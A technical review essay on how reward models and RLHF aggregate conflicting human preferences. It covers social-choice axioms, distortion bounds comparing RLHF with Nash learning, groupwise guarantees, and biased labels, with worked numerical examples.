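Real reward models are far more flexible than linear ones, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that some added flexibility does not guarantee that the axioms hold. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct preferences for which the Bradley-Terry fit violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The construction needs only three evaluators and two features, though the number of responses grows with the degree, from 4 for linear rewards to 112 for degree 10. They also prove that unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given a suitable bound on the parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers of fixed size.

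For any given set of responses, a flexible enough model can assign each one any score, so it again matches the Borda count and satisfies unanimity. The theorems show only that no fixed degree or width is enough for every set of responses.

Developers could also use richer features. If the features don't distinguish two responses, the model must give them the same reward, even if people clearly prefer one. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) find that richer features remove this error but can expose majority cycles that no scores can fit. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

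*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, from October 2026, measures how often violations occur in real data and proposes an algorithm to reduce them. The algorithm lists all unanimous and majority preferences, dropping some majority preferences where there are cycles. It then gives each response a linear reward plus an individual correction, and looks for small corrections that put all the listed pairs in the right order. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so only the linear part can score new responses. The algorithm therefore also penalises every pair that the linear part alone fails to separate by a set margin.

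The researchers tested the linear part on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They used 500 questions, and so 2,000 statements, first with 768 features per statement and then with fewer. The table shows how many pairs each method ranked the wrong way:

| Type of pair | Bradley-Terry, 768 features | New algorithm, 768 features | Bradley-Terry, 250 features | New algorithm, 250 features |
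| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| Other majority | 22.71% | 1.72% | 29.69% | 24.73% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% | 23.91% | 20.60% |

Linear Bradley-Terry models reverse unanimous preferences in practice, though not often when they have many features. The new algorithm reversed far fewer unanimous pairs than Bradley-Terry with 768 features, but more with 150, 200, 250 or 500. One possible reason for the extra reversals is that the new algorithm penalises reversing a 5–0 preference no more than reversing a 3–2 one, while the Bradley-Terry loss gives more weight to lopsided votes.

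The large advantage with 768 features is also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted violations on the same comparisons they used for fitting. With that many features, a method can do well partly by memorising the data. The researchers also limited the Bradley-Terry fit to 100 steps, which may have worsened its results.

### Responses nobody has compared

These theorems and measurements all concern a fixed set of responses that evaluators have compared. A reward model that reverses a unanimous preference in its data also violates Dai and Fleisig's axiom, at least with ε = 0, so the failures carry over. The guarantees are limited to the compared responses. Leximax Copeland subject to PO respects unanimous preferences among those, but it may still reverse a unanimous preference between two new responses.

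Hollender and Kraiczy have one positive result that covers every possible response. It relies on a property of linear models: an evaluator's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their features. Suppose the data cover all directions equally, every difference has length 1, and at least two evaluators have vectors pointing in different directions. Then a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss respects every unanimous preference, including those between unseen responses.

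The proof uses the symmetry of the data. For a reward vector of a given length, the loss on one evaluator's choices depends only on the angle between the reward vector and the evaluator's vector, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the reward vector went against a change that everyone wants, turning it toward that change would reduce its angle to every evaluator's vector and so lower the loss. The original vector therefore can't have been the best fit.

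This guarantee also extends to unseen evaluators. If everyone in the population prefers a to b, then so does everyone in the sample, so a reward that respects the sample's unanimous preferences also respects the population's. The same reasoning doesn't apply to majority preferences, because most of a sample can prefer a while most of the population prefers b.

No real dataset is this uniform. Developers can rescale differences to length 1, but covering all directions evenly might require reweighting the data or collecting more comparisons. Rescaling is necessary because Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail if the lengths vary, even when the directions are evenly spread.

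Pairwise majority consistency fails even with ideal data, though Dai and Fleisig doubt that it is desirable in this setting. If 51% of evaluators share one vector and 49% share another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it follow the other group instead. A mixture of the two vectors may well be preferable.

Ideal data doesn't guarantee the new Condorcet consistency either. Suppose Ana's vector is (10, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), and both always choose the response they prefer. Ana would make the same choices if her vector were (1, 0), so by symmetry the fitted reward gives detail and warmth equal weight. It therefore lowers the score for a change that adds 1 unit of detail and removes 2 units of warmth. But Ana would gain 10 from that change and Ben would lose 2, so average utility would rise by 4.

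## How much welfare can be lost by learning from comparisons?

Ana's and Ben's choices lead the fitted reward astray because they don't show that Ana cares ten times as much as Ben. Social choice theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion. They suppose that each voter has a utility for every candidate but submits only a ranking. The distortion of a voting rule is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what the rule selects, where the worst case covers all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best candidate, and a distortion of 3 means that it may deliver only a third of what was possible. (Dai and Fleisig describe distortion as a difference, but the standard measure is a ratio.)

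The Borda count can do arbitrarily badly by this measure. Suppose three voters rank four candidates. The first voter ranks them a, x, b, c, the second b, x, c, a, and the third c, x, a, b. Everyone's second choice, x, wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. But each voter may value their favourite at 1 and the rest at almost nothing. Then a, b and c each have an average utility of about 1/3, and x has almost none.

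Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that plurality, which counts only first choices, has the lowest distortion of any rule without randomness, even though social choice theorists widely disregard it. Even its distortion grows with the square of the number of candidates. The Borda count may look better when the output is a ranking instead of a winner, a setting closer to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig cite numerical experiments from 2019 in which it came close to optimal in that setting.

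Dai and Fleisig describe the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues as axiomatic and focused on how voters behave. They see axioms as only one of several useful approaches and call distortion a key perspective, because it measures loss relative to information the voting rule cannot access, such as hidden context. Distortion also quantifies the loss, whereas a rule either satisfies an axiom or violates it.

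But Dai and Fleisig don't think the definition from social choice can simply be copied to RLHF. Complete, error-free ballots rule out many possible utilities, but comparisons in RLHF are sparse and noisy. The Bradley-Terry model gives every set of choices a nonzero probability whatever the utilities are, so strictly speaking the data don't rule out any utilities.

### Weights on features

Dai and Fleisig therefore suggest keeping the idea behind distortion but changing its form. They give each feature j a weight wⱼ that scales its importance, and they suggest two ways to interpret this weight.

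In the first reading, the labels are biased. Evaluators choose as if their reward for a response with features a were θ₁w₁a₁ + … + θ_d w_d a_d, but their true utility is ⟨θ, a⟩, which doesn't include the bias weights w. Suppose an evaluator's true weights on length and accuracy are 1 and 2, but a bias toward long text multiplies the weight on length by 4. A long response with features (1, 0) has a true utility of 1, and an accurate response with features (0, 1) has a true utility of 2. The evaluator labels them as if their utilities were 4 and 2, and so picks the long response 88% of the time. Collecting more labels with the same bias would make the reward model more likely to rank the long response higher.

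In the second reading, the labels are sound, but errors about some features matter more than others. Dai and Fleisig give the example of someone who prefers both longer text and text without gendered stereotypes, but cares more that the model learns the preference about stereotypes correctly. A reward model that is slightly wrong about length is better for this person than one that is slightly wrong about stereotypes, even if both predict the person's choices equally well.

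To get a worst-case measure, Dai and Fleisig propose averaging over the randomness in people's choices, assuming some relationship between θ and w, and taking the worst case over the values that fit the observed choices. An assumption like this is needed because biased labels depend only on the products θⱼwⱼ. For example, labelled weights of 4 and 2 could come from the biased evaluator above or from someone who actually cares most about length.

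Suppose developers know that evaluators weigh accuracy correctly and exaggerate length by a factor between 1 and 4. The true weight on length then lies between 1 and 4, so the long response could be worth anywhere from half as much as the accurate one to twice as much. Always giving either response risks a ratio of 2, while giving each half the time guarantees a ratio of at most 4/3. Standard reward fitting would score the long response higher. Dai and Fleisig make the proposal but prove nothing about it.

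### Users who disagree

Gölz and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, cite Dai and Fleisig's call for work on distortion but take another route. They leave out w and look for the hidden information in the differences between users. They fix one prompt and a finite set of responses. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers x to y with probability

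σ(β · (u(x) − u(y)))

Here β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. It is unrelated to the earlier β, which set the strength of the drift penalty. At β = 4.6, for example, a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. The method learns from an unlimited number of comparisons by randomly drawn users. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the final policy.

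Noise helps because the frequency of a voter's choices carries some information about the intensity of their preferences. In an ordinary election, a voter who slightly prefers a to b and one who strongly prefers it submit the same ballot. When choices are noisy, the first voter chooses a slightly more than half the time and the second chooses it nearly always. With this information, the distortion of good rules no longer has to grow with the number of alternatives.

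However, the information is incomplete because the logistic curve flattens. Suppose β = 5, about 19.9% of users value a at 1 and b at 0, and the rest value a at 0 and b at 0.1.

| | Share of users | Value of a | Value of b | Chance of picking a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Second group | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.199 on average | 0.080 on average | 50% |

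The first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second's, but its chance of picking a is only about four times as far from 50%. Each response wins half the comparisons, although a is about two and a half times as good on average. Swapping a and b would not change the comparisons, so no rule can use them to determine which response is better.

With two responses, a rule can limit the damage by giving each half the time. This hardly helps if there are a hundred responses and only one of them is like a. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user and many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

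(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.53 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency (Definition 3.2) requires a to outscore b if a's average utility is higher by more than the margin. For any margin below 0.119, the definition requires a to score higher for the population in the table, and b to score higher for the population with a and b exchanged. The comparisons can't distinguish these two populations, which implies that no rule given one comparison per user always satisfies the definition.

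That inference relies on a lopsided population, in which a few people care a lot and many care a little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove that if utilities are spread symmetrically around their mean, the response that wins a pairwise majority also has the higher average utility. Their method fits the reward to which side wins each comparison and ignores how confident the reward model is, so it recovers the right order in the symmetric case. In tests on simulated users modelled on real people, without assuming symmetry, it disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard reward fitting.

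Aouad and colleagues also explain which users standard fitting underweights. With linear rewards and normally distributed differences between responses, the fitted vector points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' vectors, where each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. People with strong preferences choose predictably, so their choices vary less and they count for less than their utilities warrant.

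### RLHF and Nash learning

If nothing limits how far the policy may drift from the original model, RLHF produces a policy that always gives the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023. NLHF doesn't use a reward model. It looks for a policy whose responses users prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy.

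Such a policy always exists, though it may have to vary its answers. For the five voters and three colours, the policy always outputs blue, the Condorcet winner. In the earlier majority cycle among a, b and c, it outputs each a third of the time. With no limit on drift, NLHF is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn developed in 1984.

With a limit on drift, the comparison is with the best policy that stays within the same limit. For large β, the results are roughly as follows:

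| | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | Between β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β |
| NLHF | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any rule, one comparison per user | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

NLHF therefore has the best possible guarantee, and the proof is short. Write U for average utility. At β = 5, the shape of the logistic curve implies that the share of users who prefer x to y exceeds one half by at most

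1.25 · U(x) − 0.493 · U(y)

Let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the best policy. NLHF wins at least half the time, so this expression can't be negative. NLHF's average utility is therefore at least 0.493/1.25, or 39%, of the best policy's, so its distortion is at most 2.53. The same bound holds with a limit on drift, because the best policy within the limit is one of those that NLHF must beat at least half the time. For RLHF without a limit, Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice, so their upper bound is the square of 2.53, about 6.4.

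RLHF can do much worse with a limit, as an example based on their construction shows. Take β = 5 again. Suppose 97.5% of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 2.5% value b at 1 and a and c at 0. Then a beats c in 3.0% of comparisons, and b beats c in 3.1% because the small group almost always picks b over c. If nearly all comparisons involve c, these rates determine the rewards, and b's reward is slightly higher than a's.

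This is harmless as long as the policy can give c. But suppose the original model gives a and b equally often and c almost never, and the limit on drift prevents the policy from giving c. RLHF then moves the policy to b, which has an average utility of 0.025, even though a has an average utility of 0.195 and 71% of users prefer a to b. If the responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can even be unbounded for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes on language models and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model could in principle be far less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

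The example depends on a big mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analysed RLHF with clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before training the policy. If the compared responses come from the original model, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible apart from the constant. Otherwise, it grows roughly in proportion to β times the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale.

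This makes the 2025 results look much less damaging for RLHF. Developers can largely avoid the mismatch by having people compare responses from the model they are about to train. NLHF still has the advantage that its guarantee doesn't depend on where the comparisons come from.

### Asking people for more

Collecting more comparisons per user doesn't help if the method ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to any number of comparisons per user for a broad class of rules, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries. Under these rules, a response that loses every pairwise majority vote gets at most an equal share of the probability. A rule that uses each person's answers together can avoid the bound.

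The earlier example shows how if we add a response c that everyone values exactly as they value b. Each pair still splits evenly. If each user independently compares a with b and a with c, a wins both 31% of the time. If each user instead compares b with a and b with c, b wins both only 25% of the time. The difference comes from the first group, whose members pick a almost every time.

Having each user choose once among three responses is also enough here. Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, users choose a 38% of the time and b and c 31% each. If users could choose only between a and b, even two choices per user would not reveal which is better.

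Halpern and colleagues report that in linear models meeting mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. Having each person pick the best of three options does much the same in a related model. Developers could then pursue goals other than average utility. For example, they might prefer a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. These methods require data that ordinary RLHF either doesn't collect or discards.

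### Groups with different favourites

Some groups can lose a lot of welfare even when the average is good. If half the users value only a and the other half only b, any single policy gives at most half the average utility of a chatbot that knows each user's group and gives everyone their favourite.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents a method for this. Developers name the groups in advance, and the groups may overlap. The method keeps a policy for each group and answers each user with a mixture of the policies for that user's groups. Each user makes one comparison, which updates every policy in that user's mixture.

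With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, relative to the best single policy for that group. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the limit on drift allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. But if group membership is unrelated to preferences, the method can't improve on the old bound.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They treated the ratings as utilities and gave the method one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-off group, the method's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for choosing a coffee uniformly at random. NLHF had improved the average at the expense of some groups.

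In these tests, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory provides no guarantee, yet the losses were modest. The bounds describe the worst possible populations, so they don't predict the loss in a particular one. The tests also used only four coffees, far fewer than the responses a chatbot can write.

### Other prompts and biased labels

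Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, as though developers could choose the best policy for each prompt separately. They leave out how judgments about one prompt carry over to another, which Dai and Fleisig describe as half of the problem. A reward model that generalises badly could cause welfare losses that these bounds don't include.

They also leave out the bias that Dai and Fleisig's proposal includes, because they assume that users choose noisily but with odds that always follow true utility. Brodkey and colleagues make the same assumption. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) comes closer to addressing bias. It bounds how much performance a policy loses when a labeller has mistaken beliefs about the agent being trained. The bound is zero if those beliefs cause no error in how the labeller values actions, and it rises with the size of the error.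 But this loss comes from false beliefs, whereas distortion concerns what a population with conflicting preferences loses.

Collecting more comparisons from each person would not remove the bias either. It would at best reveal the weights behind the evaluator's labels, which are 4 for length and 2 for accuracy. To recover the true weights, 1 for length and 2 for accuracy, developers need separate evidence about the bias, for instance from pairs in which one response is a copy of the other padded with filler.
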